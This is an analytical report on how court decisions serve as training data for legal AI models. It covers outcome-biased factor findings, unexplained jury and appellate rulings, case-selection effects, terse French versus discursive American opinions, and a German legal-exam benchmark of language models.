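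The board's findings, like a court's account of the facts, may also reflect the result. The draft gives a clear example in the twelfth factor, the extent of potential confusion, which predicts results well only because it nearly repeats the final question. Reichert calls it "the outcome wearing a factor's mask". The first factor may have the same problem to a lesser degree if a panel that has decided to refuse registration emphasizes what the two marks share.

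The sharp boundary in the results fits this suspicion. The outcome flips almost completely once both findings favor confusion, although similarity is a matter of degree and marks that are only somewhat alike might be expected to produce mixed results. Reichert's explanation is that the board asks whether the marks are similar enough and ignores any further degree of similarity. The same pattern would appear if the board wrote its findings to fit its decision. The language model may have sharpened the boundary further, since it had access to the result when it scored the factors. Readers can use the model's quotations to check what the board wrote, but not what the board thought before it decided.

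The method could also hide the influence of other factors. Suppose a mark's fame makes the board more likely to call an imitation similar. Fame would then affect the result through the first factor, and a statistical model that includes the first factor would show little or no separate effect of fame.

Beebe warned that his sequence of questions probably does not describe how judges reasoned, and that the result may have influenced the findings as much as the findings influenced the result. He also found evidence that judges don't adjust every finding to match the result. In opinions where the marks were dissimilar and the defendant won, only about half of the other factors went against the plaintiff. Similar marks and related goods very likely matter most, but the 99% figure probably exaggerates how completely they determine the result.

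A better test would have people rate each factor from the two marks, the goods and the evidence the parties filed, without seeing the opinion or knowing who won. If the first two ratings still predicted almost every result, Reichert's conclusion would be much stronger. If accuracy fell to, say, 80%, and adding ratings for fame and actual confusion raised it again, the minor factors would be influencing results in ways the opinions don't show.

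### Three ways to score the same cases

An invented example shows how little we can learn from a high score about the rule that produced it. In the table, + means a factor favors confusion and − means it doesn't. The simple count follows the majority of the five factors. The two-factor rule requires similar marks and related goods. The last method weights the factors 6, 3, 2, 1 and 1, in column order, and finds confusion if the total is above zero.

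| Case | Similar marks | Related goods | Strong older mark | Bad faith | Actual confusion | Simple count | Two-factor rule | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | + | + | + | + | + | Confusion | Confusion | Confusion (+13) |
| B | + | + | − | − | − | No confusion | Confusion | Confusion (+5) |
| C | + | − | + | + | + | Confusion | No confusion | Confusion (+7) |
| D | − | + | + | + | − | Confusion | No confusion | No confusion (−1) |
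| E | − | − | − | − | − | No confusion | No confusion | No confusion (−13) |

Suppose courts use the weights, and that of 1,000 opinions, 980 look like A or E and 20 look like C. The two-factor rule will be right 98% of the time but get every case like C wrong. The simple count will always be right, even though no court counted, because the sample has no cases like B or D, which are the only ones that can show the count is wrong.

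Stampeding removes such cases from the record. A judge who uses the weights will rule for the plaintiff in B. If she then describes the older mark as fairly strong and treats one misdirected phone call as actual confusion, her opinion will show four factors to one. All three methods then give the right answer, so readers can't tell from the opinion which one she used.

### What a model would learn

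The effect of outcome training depends on what the model is given as input. If it is given the court's findings, it will quickly learn the two-factor rule, which is little use in a new case that has no findings yet. If it is given descriptions of the marks, the goods and the evidence, it has to learn what courts treat as similar, which is the difficult part. Stampeded findings can't mislead it then unless they have leaked into the descriptions. But outcome training puts little pressure on it to learn about famous marks or crowded markets. Only 23 of the 4,757 comparisons in Reichert's draft broke the two-factor rule, so a model that got all of them wrong would lose less than half a percentage point of accuracy.

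A model that imitates opinions will tend to write that seven factors out of eight favor the winner, and so sound more certain about close cases than it should. It may also learn that the quality of the defendant's goods can support either side. Grading each step has the same weakness if the grader uses the court's own findings as the answer key. For board decisions, a reward like Lee and colleagues' could give most of its credit for issues to eleven findings that hardly affect the result.

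The opinions still contain information that the results don't. The point about bike shops in the TREK case can teach a model that fame can make up for unrelated goods when the same shoppers will see both products. The model could then apply that idea to a famous surfboard brand and a new sunscreen. It would learn much less from the label "confusion found".

The eleven minor factors therefore add little to predictions of ordinary registration decisions. But a model that gives advice or drafts decisions needs them, because a factor that rarely changes a result can still be excellent evidence in a particular case. In *Guild Mortgage* (2019), two companies had used their marks side by side for more than forty years with no known confusion, which is strong evidence that consumers are unlikely to be confused. The board didn't discuss this history, and the federal appeals court sent the case back.

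A developer should therefore include all the factors but favor opinions in which the factors point in different directions and the court explains why one side's factors prevailed. Opinions in which the defendant won are a good place to look, since Beebe found much less stampeding in them. After training, the developer could use the changed-fact test, making the older brand famous or obscure to see whether the model changes its answer only in cases close enough for fame to matter.

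## Decisions issued without full reasons

Many decisions come with few reasons or none, although trademark judges often write up more findings than they need. Juries announce a winner without explanation, appeals courts sometimes affirm in one word, and the US Supreme Court has suspended major rulings in a single paragraph. A developer can train a model on the outcomes of these decisions, but they offer little reasoning to learn from. The cases that do get opinions are also not representative of those that don't.

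### Jury verdicts

In a general verdict, the jury says only who wins and, in a civil case, how much money the winner gets. Suppose a jury had decided *Marsh v. Pell*, under instructions to find for Marsh only if Pell owed her loyalty, took a commission and lacked her consent. If the jurors followed their instructions, a verdict for Marsh means they found all three. A plaintiff's loss is a much vaguer label, because a verdict for Pell shows only that he won at least one point, which fits seven combinations of answers.

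A US federal judge can ask a jury for a special verdict, in which the jury answers written questions about the facts and the judge applies the law. The judge can also attach questions to a general verdict. Either method would give a developer three labels for *Marsh v. Pell* instead of one. But the answers can contradict each other or the verdict, and the judge may then have to order a new trial.

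American courts mostly refuse to examine jurors' thinking after a verdict. A rule reproduced in Crushendo's *Federal Rules of Evidence* bars jurors from testifying about their deliberations or what influenced anyone's vote, with exceptions for outside information, outside pressure and mistakes in filling out the verdict form. The rule protects jurors from harassment by the losing side and lets them speak freely, but it also protects bad verdicts. In *Tanner v. United States* (1987), reproduced by FindLaw, a juror said that several others had drunk alcohol at lunch throughout the trial and slept through the afternoons. The trial court refused to hear jurors' testimony about this, and the Supreme Court agreed.

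In *Warger v. Shauers* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule against using jurors' testimony about deliberations to challenge a verdict, even when the testimony was offered to show that a juror had lied during jury selection. In 2017, the Court made an exception for cases where a juror clearly states that racial bias led him to convict. *Becoming Penelopes*, a law review note, traces this history and argues for an approach that would better guard against misconduct.

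In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights considered whether a trial can be fair if the jury never explains a conviction. A Belgian jury had convicted Taxquet of taking part in the murder of a minister of state. According to Dalloz actualité, the trial lasted nearly three months and the jury answered 32 questions, only four of which concerned Taxquet.

In *Taxquet v. Belgium*, the European Court of Human Rights held that juries need not give reasons, but that the accused must be able to understand the verdict. According to a later summary in Lexploria, a legal database, missing reasons can be made up for by the judge's guidance to the jurors on the law and the evidence, and by precise questions for them to answer. Taxquet won because the court found that neither the indictment nor the questions contained enough detail about his part in the crime. In *Lhermitte v.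 Belgium* (2016), the court found the safeguards adequate.

These substitutes are also useful to a developer. A judge's instructions state the rule the jury had to apply, so a record of the evidence, instructions and verdict contains much more law than the verdict alone.

Reasons are less reliable when someone other than the decision-maker adds them later. Norway's Supreme Court began requiring judges, in exceptional cases, to explain a jury's conviction without the jurors' help. A separate opinion in *Taxquet* questioned these explanations because the judges had not taken part in the jury's deliberations.

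### Short and one-word rulings on appeal

Appeals courts save time by labeling most of their rulings "unpublished". Anyone can usually read these rulings online, but the court does not treat them as binding precedent. The table covers the 24,318 appeals that the regional federal courts of appeals decided on the merits in the year to September 2025, not counting consolidated cases. Its figures come from U.S. Courts' *Table B-12*.

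| Type of ruling | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published, with reasons | 3,420 | 14.1% |
| Unpublished, with reasons | 19,728 | 81.1% |
| Without comment | 1,169 | 4.8% |

Unpublished rulings made up 85.9% of the total, compared with 85.6% in the previous year's *Table B-12* (2025). Most unpublished rulings give some reasons, so a developer who excludes them discards nearly six explained decisions for every one kept.

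Of the 1,169 rulings issued without comment, 996 came from the Eighth Circuit, which decided more than half of its appeals that way. A national dataset of unexplained appeals would therefore mostly reflect the practice of one court, which covers seven states. Pleters (2026) describes how the same court has also blocked major policies without explanation, including the Biden administration's student debt relief.

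The usual defense of short rulings is workload. The regional courts have 167 authorized judgeships and decide about 146 appeals a year for each, though retired judges who still hear cases lighten the load. Many of these appeals only require applying settled law to ordinary facts, so a full opinion would teach other lawyers little.

A federal rule lets lawyers cite unpublished opinions issued since 2007 in any federal appeals court. Each court decides how much weight to give them, and most treat them as persuasive at best. The federal appeals court in New York calls such rulings summary orders and gives them no precedential effect. California's state courts generally forbid lawyers to cite unpublished opinions.

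The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals and is not in the table, can give even less explanation. Its Rule 36, quoted in *Surf's up* (Hendrix, Schroeder and Ferrill, 2015), lets it affirm without an opinion under certain conditions, for example when the evidence supports the jury's verdict and an opinion would have no value as precedent. The judgment then consists of little more than the word "affirmed". By mid-2026, 673 of 1,634 appeals (41%) from one kind of patent-office proceeding had ended this way, according to the law firm Finnegan. The law professor Dennis Crouch argues that a statute requires an opinion in appeals from the patent office, according to Managing IP's *Should the Federal Circuit stop issuing Rule 36 affirmances?*

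The Federal Circuit has said that a Rule 36 judgment approves only the result, and neither endorses nor rejects the lower court's reasoning. A developer who treats the lower court's opinion as the reasons for the affirmance would therefore be crediting the Federal Circuit with reasoning it has not endorsed.

The court is issuing fewer Rule 36 judgments. The law firm Sterne Kessler puts them at 17% of the court's decisions in 2025, down from about 30% in earlier years. Fed Circuit Blog (2026) cites a Bloomberg Law count of 94 such judgments in 2025, the first total below 100 since 2007. After criticism from patent lawyers and academics, the court has been writing more opinions, mainly nonprecedential ones.

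### Emergency orders as precedents

The US Supreme Court also rules on urgent requests, often from a party that wants to suspend a lower court's order while the lawsuit continues. The justices usually have little time and hear no oral argument. If they grant such a request, they issue a stay, often with little or no explanation. Since 2025 the Court has told lower courts to take these orders into account in similar cases, so the orders are a practical test of whether an unexplained outcome can guide judges.

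In May 2025 the Supreme Court allowed President Trump to keep dismissed members of two independent agencies out of office while their lawsuits continued. The order, *Trump v. Wilcox*, gave a short explanation, mainly about which side faced greater harm. According to the government's lawyer (Sauer, 2025), a trial judge declined to follow the order two months later in a similar case, partly because the order cited no substantive case law for its weighing of harms.

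In *Trump v. Boyle* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court then stayed an order reinstating members of a third agency, saying the case was "squarely controlled" by *Wilcox*. The Court added that interim orders like *Wilcox* don't finally settle the merits but do "inform how a court should exercise its equitable discretion in like cases." Justice Kagan objected in dissent that the Court was "layering nothing on nothing" by resting one barely explained order on another.

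In August 2025 the Court partly granted another request, in *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*. It suspended judgments that had reversed the cancellation of medical research grants, citing an earlier emergency order about education grants. The American Association of University Professors' *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2025), a filing in a different lawsuit, reproduces the ruling. Justice Gorsuch wrote separately that lower-court judges are "never free to defy" the Court's decisions, and that the earlier order's reasoning was clear and binding. Only Justice Kavanaugh joined him, so his opinion was not the Court's.

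The justices' votes suggest that the earlier order was less clear than Gorsuch thought. Four would have granted the government's request in full, four would have denied it in full, and Justice Barrett cast the deciding vote. She thought the trial court probably lacked power over the canceled grants but could review the agency's guidance on future funding. Gorsuch thought the earlier order ruled out both challenges.

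Three days later, the American Association of University Professors argued that the new order did not affect its case over Harvard's funding, because that case relied on a different statute. The law professor Vladeck argues in *169. Emergency Orders as Precedents* that when judges have to guess why the Court acted, what counts as a "like" case often depends on the judge. Both lower courts in *Boyle* had distinguished *Wilcox* on grounds he considers plausible.

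The Fourth Circuit's *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration* (2026) was an easier test, because the Supreme Court had issued its stay in the same case. A trial judge had barred staff of DOGE, the Trump administration's government-efficiency unit, from seeing personal data at the Social Security Administration. The Supreme Court stayed that injunction without saying which part of the legal standard the plaintiffs had failed to meet.

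In April 2026, nine of the Fourth Circuit's fifteen judges voted to cancel the injunction. Six thought the stay controlled the result. The other three relied on their own finding that the plaintiffs had not shown irreparable harm. Judge Richardson, who thought the stay was binding, admitted that "the order doesn't tell us why."

His point resembles the problem with a jury verdict for Pell. A plaintiff who wants this kind of injunction must show four things: likely success, likely irreparable harm, a favorable balance of hardships, and an injunction that serves the public interest. A plaintiff who fails to show any one of them loses, so the stay is consistent with 15 different combinations of failures. The stay could settle the same dispute in the same procedural posture, but it was a poor guide to a case with different facts. Judge Wilkinson, another of the six, did not think such an order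 should always bind courts in a separate case with arguably similar facts.

McFadden and Kapoor (2026), a federal judge and a Justice Department lawyer, propose a scale for how much weight emergency orders carry as precedent. Under it, a grant of emergency relief with a majority opinion binds lower courts. A grant without one is precedent only for what the Court must have found to grant relief. An unexplained denial generally has no weight as precedent. A developer could use the same scale to decide how much a model should learn from each order.

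A dispute over temporary protected status, which lets people from countries in crisis live and work in the United States, shows what full reasons add. In May 2025 the Supreme Court let the government end this status for a group of Venezuelans. SCOTUSblog notes that the order did not address the justices' reasoning. The trial judge ruled against the government again in September, and the Court suspended that ruling too.

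In *Mullin v. Doe* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court fully decided the cases of Syrians and Haitians. According to the National Constitution Center, the main reason was that the statute bars courts from reviewing any "determination" to end Temporary Protected Status, including the process that led to it. A judge hearing a case about another country now knows that non-constitutional challenges will fail. The first Venezuelan order, by contrast, could have rested equally well on that bar or on the balance of harms.

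In the term ending in October 2025, the Supreme Court for the first time decided more cases through unexplained orders than after oral argument, according to a July 2026 ProPublica analysis carried in Techdirt's *emergency docket*. Sometimes even the outcome of an order is unclear. Vladeck (2026) reports in *249. The Language of Supreme Court Stays* that in September 2026 the boilerplate wording of a stay about Missouri's election map left many people confused about what the Court had suspended.

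### Which disputes get an opinion

Most disputes never reach a judge's decision. George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained why in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). Write P₁ for the plaintiff's estimate of the chance that she will win, P₂ for the defendant's estimate of the same chance, J for the amount at stake, and C and S for the two sides' combined costs of trial and of settlement. They go to trial only if

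(P₁ − P₂) × J > C − S.

Two sides who care only about money will usually settle unless their predictions of the trial's outcome differ enough to outweigh the added cost of a trial, because otherwise some payment would leave both better off. If Pell's commission was $10,000 and a trial would cost $6,000 more than settling, their estimates of Marsh's chance of winning must differ by more than 60 percentage points. Lawyers who both give Marsh a 95% chance will settle, so the disputes that go to trial tend to be those in which it is unclear how the rule applies.

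If both sides have the same amount at stake and their predictions become very accurate, the model implies that plaintiffs will win about half of all trials, even if they would win 90% of all disputes. Real win rates often differ from half because one side may know more or have more to lose. The filter still matters for training because cases near the boundary give a false idea of how often each side wins, although Bench-Capon's experiments with the invented benefit showed that they are good for learning where the boundary lies.

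Judges also filter the cases by choosing when to write opinions. Peter Siegelman and John Donohue (1990) compared federal employment-discrimination cases with and without published opinions. About four fifths had no published opinion, and those that did differed systematically from the rest. David Hoffman, Alan Izenman and Jeffrey Lidicker (2007) examined the full dockets of about 1,000 trial-court cases and found that only about 3% of all orders, and 17% of those that applied law to facts, were fully reasoned opinions. Judges wrote such opinions mainly when they expected a higher court to review their work.

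Merritt McAlister (2021) found that many rulings counted in the federal appeals courts' official statistics were missing from the main commercial databases.

Emergency requests to the Supreme Court are a selected group of cases. *Supreme Court Abuse of the Shadow Docket Under Trump* (Bannon, 2026) reports that the Court has sided with the Trump administration in 80% of its emergency rulings. A SCOTUSblog post quotes the counterargument that the government brings the Court only a couple of dozen of its hundreds of losses, and picks those it expects to get reversed. If the government lost 300 cases, brought 30 to the Court and won 24, its success rate there would be 80%, but only 8% of its losses would have been reversed. A model trained on those 30 requests would badly overestimate the government's chances in the other 270 cases.

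### A thousand disputes

Suppose courts decide 1,000 disputes over advisers' commissions. In 600 of them, the client had signed a form disclosing the commission. The courts decide the 900 ordinary disputes with one-line orders and write opinions only in the 100 hard ones. In the hard cases with a form, for example, the disclosure was in small print on page 40. In the hard cases without a form, the adviser says he told the client about the commission by phone.

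| Dispute | Number | Client wins | Opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed form, ordinary | 540 | 27 (5%) | No |
| No form, ordinary | 360 | 342 (95%) | No |
| Signed form, hard | 60 | 36 (60%) | Yes |
| No form, hard | 40 | 28 (70%) | Yes |

A simple model's only input is whether the client signed a form. If it is trained on the outcomes of the 100 cases with opinions, it will estimate the client's chance of winning at 60% with a form and 70% without one, so it will always predict a win for the client. In the 900 ordinary disputes, it will be right 369 times, or 41%.

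The same model trained on all 1,000 outcomes will give clients with a form about an 11% chance and clients without one a 93% chance. It will be right in 95% of the ordinary disputes but only 52% of the hard ones, compared with 64% of the hard ones for the model trained on opinions. A developer who tests only on similar cases with opinions would therefore choose the model that is worse for ordinary clients.

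More detailed facts would help only partly. Even if the records mentioned the small print, the outcomes couldn't show what happens when a form is clear, because every signed form in the opinions has something wrong with it.

The courts' reasons might teach a model the rule for ordinary disputes that are missing from its training data. A judge who rules against the adviser because of the small print will often begin by saying that a signed disclosure normally defeats the claim. A model that learns this sentence has a rule for the 540 ordinary disputes with a form, although its training data includes none of them. This is a strong argument for training on reasons, but it depends on judges stating the ordinary rule, which they may skip if every lawyer knows it. The reasons also won't show that clients with clear forms still win 5% of the time.

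### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to collect outcomes from court dockets, including the outcomes of cases without opinions. Someone then has to match each outcome to facts from the parties' filings, and the federal courts charge for access to most filings. These facts would reveal less about the result than a judge's account does, but each party's filings favor its own side, and private settlements would still be missing.

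If a few ordinary disputes get opinions, a developer can give those disputes more weight. If one in 20 gets an opinion, each of those would count 20 times. In the example, the model would be trained on opinions from 27 ordinary disputes with a form, so a single unusual win for a client would change its estimate for all disputes with forms by more than three percentage points. The developer also has to know how often ordinary disputes get opinions, and if none do, weighting can't help.

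Unpublished appeals court opinions are easier to obtain, and nearly 20,000 a year give reasons. They cover more routine law than published opinions do. However, they are often brief, court staff draft many of them, and they include only cases that someone appealed.

A language model could easily write the missing reasons, but it would be writing them to fit a known result, so they might not match the court's actual reasons.

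Courts could also explain a little more. In the Social Security case, lower courts would have learned a good deal from one sentence identifying which of the four conditions had failed, even though it would have conveyed at most 3.9 bits. Writing that sentence might also have changed the decision, if giving reasons makes judges decide more carefully.

But a court can give a reason only if enough of its members agree on one. Justice Kagan has said that the justices don't usually meet to discuss emergency matters the way they do for argued cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Agenda Stuck in Legal Wrangling Despite Supreme Court Wins*. Giving hasty reasons can also do more damage than giving none. In the research-grant case, Justice Jackson complained that the Court had used half a paragraph, written without full briefing or argument, to decide the fate of hundreds of millions of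 dollars in medical research.

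## Terse civil-law judgments and discursive common-law opinions

Until 2019, the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, usually gave the reasons for a judgment in a single sentence. New York's highest court may write many pages on the same question. A model trained on French judgments therefore gets very different material from one trained on American opinions, even if the judges considered the same arguments.

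### One sentence in Paris

Lasser (2003), in *Anticipating Three Models of Judicial Control, Debate and Legitimacy*, translates a typical French judgment from 1995. A car had hit a woman on a bicycle and left her in a vegetative state. The appeal court in Rouen denied her damages for personal injury because, according to its expert, she could feel neither pain nor the loss of life's pleasures. The Cour de cassation reversed that decision. In paraphrase, its judgment runs:

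> Given article 1382 of the Civil Code; whereas a person who wrongfully causes damage must repair all of it; whereas the appeal court denied the victim compensation because she could feel nothing; whereas a vegetative state does not rule out any kind of compensation, so the appeal court violated the article; the Court quashes this part of the decision and sends the case to the appeal court in Paris.

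The judgment is a single sentence that moves from the statute to the facts to the result. Like other judgments of its kind, it cites no precedent, discusses no policy and includes no dissent. A model could learn from it which article applies, how the court reads that article, and who wins.

The model couldn't learn from the judgment why the victim's lack of feeling makes no difference. Yves Chartier, a law professor, discussed the reasons in a commentary printed beside it. As Lasser summarizes the commentary, they include respect for human dignity and uncertainty about what unconscious people experience. The judgment is consistent with both reasons, but they would lead to different results if a brain scan could prove that a patient felt nothing. Only dignity would still support full damages.

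### The same question in New York

In *McDougald v. Garber* (1989), New York's highest court considered the case of a woman in a coma after medical malpractice. The majority held that a victim must have some awareness to recover damages for lost enjoyment of life. It reasoned that money can't compensate someone for whom it has no use or meaning.

The majority admitted that a worse brain injury could therefore lead to a smaller award. It replied that raising the award to match the injury, with no benefit to the victim, would punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim. A dissenting opinion argued that losing the capacity to enjoy life is a real loss whether or not the victim knows about it, a view close to the French court's.

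A reader of this opinion knows that the brain scan would matter in New York, because proof that the patient had no awareness would defeat this part of her claim. The reader also learns the best objection to the rule and how the court answered it.

### Where French judges weigh the arguments

Lasser's main finding in *Judicial Deliberations* (2004) is that French judges also debate fairness and social needs, but do so outside the judgment. Two magistrates write papers in every case before the Cour de cassation. The reporting judge researches the law, proposes a solution and drafts the judgment. The advocate general argues for the public interest and has no vote. Both discuss past decisions, academic writing and the fairness of possible results. American judges put this kind of argument in the opinion itself.

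A French judgment is therefore poor evidence of how much the judges considered. If the papers were available, a developer could pair them with the judgment and recover much of the missing argument. But in 2003, according to Lasser, publishers printed very few each year, usually with heavy cuts.

In February 2025, a committee of the French National Assembly approved a bill to put many of these papers online. Latombe (2025) presents the bill in *Rapport sur la proposition de loi visant l'ouverture avancée des données judiciaires* and explains why the papers matter. He quotes a 2001 ruling of the European Court of Human Rights about France's highest administrative court, whose judgments were then very terse. The European Court observed that readers often needed a similar official's submissions to understand a judgment's ratio decidendi.

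The European Court of Human Rights condemned traditional French procedure in a series of rulings that Lasser discusses in another article. The reporting judge's work now has two parts. The part with the judge's personal opinion and the draft judgment remains secret from both the parties and the advocate general, according to a ruling reproduced by Lexploria.

| Document | Author | Written before the decision? | Public? |
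|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | The court | No | Yes |
| Advocate general's opinion | A magistrate without a vote | Yes | Rarely in 2003; the 2025 bill would publish it |
| Reporting judge's report | A judge with a vote | Yes | Rarely in 2003; the 2025 bill would publish it |
| Reporting judge's personal opinion and draft | A judge with a vote | Yes | No |
| Commentary beside the judgment | Usually a law professor | No | Yes |

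The third column matters because an advocate general writes without knowing the result, while someone who already knows it can write reasons to fit. If the court agrees with the advocate general, a developer has an argument that may have persuaded it, though the judges could have agreed for other reasons. If the court disagrees, the developer has a serious argument that failed, which is hard to find in a single-sentence judgment.

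The Court of Justice of the European Union is a better source for this purpose because it publishes the opinions of its advocates general. Latombe quotes a legal writer who says the court publishes them systematically, even before the judgment.

French law also bars anyone from reusing judges' identities to evaluate, compare or predict their professional behavior. A French version of the model that predicted individual US justices' votes would therefore probably be illegal. French judgments also don't record the individual votes that such a model would need.

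### The 2019 reform

Since October 1, 2019, the Cour de cassation has written all its judgments in ordinary sentences and numbered paragraphs. Each judgment has separate parts for the facts and procedure, the grounds of appeal, and the order. Deumier (2019) reports that France's constitutional court and highest administrative court have also moved away from writing each judgment as a single sentence, at least in some decisions.

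The new format makes judgments easier to read and to divide into training records, but it doesn't by itself add any reasons. The court adds those in what it calls enriched reasoning, which its first president, Christophe Soulard, describes in *De la rédaction en style direct à la motivation enrichie*. A traditional judgment states a principle and checks the lower court's decision against it. An enriched judgment also justifies the principle, and can cite precedents and foreign law and explain why the court rejected other solutions. In a 2023 case about crimes committed in Syria, for example, the court openly relied on a UK Supreme Court decision.

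The court reserves enriched reasoning for its most important cases, such as those that overturn its earlier case law or raise a new question. Soulard says it can't write this way in every case because it has no system for choosing which appeals to hear. It can reject weak appeals without giving specific reasons.

Most of the available judgments are probably still in the old style. By February 2025, the official website had 541,000 decisions of the Cour de cassation. If the court still decided about 30,000 cases a year, as it did in 2000, at most 30% of those decisions would date from after the reform.

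A model trained mainly on the older judgments would learn to write as though the statute alone determined every result. *Renforcer la confiance dans le processus de décision* (2025), a report by a Cour de cassation working group, acknowledges that people long saw judicial reasons as an "illusion" meant to hide the judge's power.

### Result first or result last

German courts state the result first and then justify it. German law students learn the opposite order, called the opinion style. They identify a rule that might apply, define its conditions, compare the facts with those conditions, and then reach a conclusion. In *Marsh v. Pell*, a German judge would begin by ordering Pell to pay, while a student would begin by asking whether Marsh might have a claim to the commission.

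The order affects what a language model learns, because it writes from beginning to end. When the result y comes before the reasons z, the training objective splits into

log p(y, z | x) = log p(y | x) + log p(z | x, y).

The first term trains the model to predict the result directly from the facts x, and the second trains it to justify a result it has already written, so its written reasons can't help it find the result. A developer could move the result to the end, but the judge's reasons would still be a defense of that result and might omit possibilities the judge had rejected. In the Chinese training study by Kang and colleagues, models that learned from backward rationales were much worse at responding to a changed fact. The order of the final text matters less for a model that reasons privately before answering.

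*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on 596 German exam cases and 531 short yes-or-no questions. The models had to answer the exam cases in the opinion style and explain their yes-or-no answers. One of the 12, GPT-5.4-mini, also graded all the answers, including its own, against expert solutions.

On the 581 exam cases that a law journal had already published, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, averaging 61.8 points out of 100 and passing 83% of the cases. Llama 4 passed only 4%. On 15 new cases, people (mostly law students) averaged 50.0 points without AI and 65.7 with it, while Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 69.3. Stronger models have appeared since.

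The researchers also counted answers in which the result and the reasoning did not match. They use "application" to mean connecting the facts to the conditions of the rule.

| | Exam cases | Short questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 6,959 | 6,365 |
| Right result, weak application | 18 | 175 |
| Wrong result, sound application | 16 | 222 |
| Share in which they came apart | 0.5% | 6.2% |

These figures seem to favor outcome training, because rewarding right answers would seldom reward weak reasoning. But the same grader scored both the result and the reasoning, and it had access to the expert's answer. It may have scored weak reasoning too highly when that reasoning led to the expected result.

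The short questions give some reason to suspect this. Of the models' 1,541 wrong answers, 1,319 lacked sound application. If poor reasoning led to right and wrong answers about equally often, roughly as many right answers should have had poor application, but the grader flagged only 175. Answers with middling application, which count as neither weak nor sound, explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

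The exam figure is also hard to compare with a court's decision. An exam case can raise many issues, and the grader gives partial credit for the result, so one wrong conclusion doesn't necessarily make the whole result count as wrong.

Human grades aren't a firm standard either. When three experts graded the same answer without knowing who wrote it, their highest and lowest scores differed by an average of 23.9 points. The automatic grader's scores correlated with the experts' average at 0.76 for answers by people and 0.64 for answers by models. Labels for legal reasoning are therefore much noisier than labels for steps in a mathematical proof.

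### Fuller reasons in China

In guidance issued in June 2018, China's Supreme People's Court told judges to explain more carefully how they found the facts and applied the law. China Justice Observer's *Chinese Judges Learning How to Write Reasons for Judgment* (2019) describes problems with many earlier judgments. Some were only two or three pages long and consisted mostly of extracts from the parties' claims and a list of evidence. Some judges copied old judgments and changed little more than the names and amounts of money. Judges also worried that a longer explanation would expose more mistakes to the parties and the appeal court.

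If copies of a judgment appear in both the training and test data, a model can score well by remembering the text. Developers should therefore remove near-duplicates before dividing the cases, and test separately on judgments from before and after the guidance.

*Top court directs judges nationwide to improve quality of written verdicts* (Cao, 2018) reports that, under the guidance, judges should explain more, especially in death-penalty cases, appeals, retrials, and complex or new kinds of dispute. If judges follow it, the best explanations will come from unusual cases, as they do in France. China Justice Observer doubted in 2019 that overworked judges would have time to write these explanations.

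### Whether style reflects thinking

There is little evidence that judges in terse traditions decide more mechanically than other judges. If they did, their short judgments could be an accurate record of how they think. *Interpreting Precedents* (1997), edited by Neil MacCormick and Robert Summers, compares how courts in several European countries and the United States use past decisions. It finds that precedent plays an important part in all of these systems, whether or not it is formally binding. The book relies on legal scholars' descriptions of their own systems, so it is better evidence of legal practice than of what individual judges think.

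In the seven-country version of the war-crimes appeal, a more direct test of the question, 299 judges read the same file on a computer that recorded which documents they used. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann et al., 2021) reports that document use and written reasons differed between countries, but not between common-law and civil-law systems.

*The ICTY Experiment*, an earlier summary of the project, differs somewhat from the published article, which deserves more weight where the two conflict. The summary reported that judges' use of the documents showed no detectable national pattern and that only their written reasons fit the clichés about their countries. In both accounts, judges from the two traditions did not detectably differ in how they used the materials.

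The time a judge spent on a document in the experiment is only a rough sign of what the judge was thinking. The study also averaged only about 43 judges per country, so it could have missed modest differences. Even so, a developer shouldn't assume from a one-sentence judgment that a French judge ignored precedent or fairness.

Long opinions don't guarantee candor either. The American judges in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment come from a discursive tradition, yet none mentioned the defendant's character.

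### Clean rules, rhetoric and rejected reasons

The two styles suit different parts of training. In *BenGER*, weaker models often argued from the wrong legal rule. French judgments could help because they name the statute at the start and briefly link it to the result. The strongest models more often wrote long answers that treated the main problems superficially. One-sentence judgments would not help much with that, but *McDougald* at least shows how judges answer a serious objection.

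Longer opinions also contain more that a model shouldn't learn as law. Lasser argues that the American system relies mainly on the opinion to show that a decision is legitimate, while France relies more on the selection, training and supervision of its judges. If he is right, American judges have a stronger motive to write persuasively, and a model that imitates them will learn their rhetoric along with their reasons. It will also learn non-binding remarks as law unless someone labels them.

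*Questioning judicial deliberations*, a review of Lasser's book, disagrees about France, arguing that its system depends far more on the interplay between the court and the legislature. If so, a developer should also check whether parliament later changed the statute, because even a clearly stated reading of it may no longer be law.

Separate opinions are useful because they contain reasons that the majority rejected. A model trained on both opinions in *McDougald* could learn the best case for each side and which side won in New York. The Cour de cassation doesn't publish separate opinions, partly because its judges must keep their deliberations secret. Its 2025 working group considered three options: signed separate opinions, anonymous ones, and separate opinions used only during deliberation. The third would help judges test their reasoning but wouldn't produce any published text for training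 a model.

A developer shouldn't label a dissent as simply wrong, because a court may later adopt its position. Soulard gives the example of *Murdoch v. Murdoch*, in which the Canadian judge Bora Laskin argued in dissent that a divorced woman could claim a share of property she had contributed to through unpaid work. The Supreme Court of Canada later adopted that position. A label that records the court, the date and whether the argument won would still be accurate after such a change.
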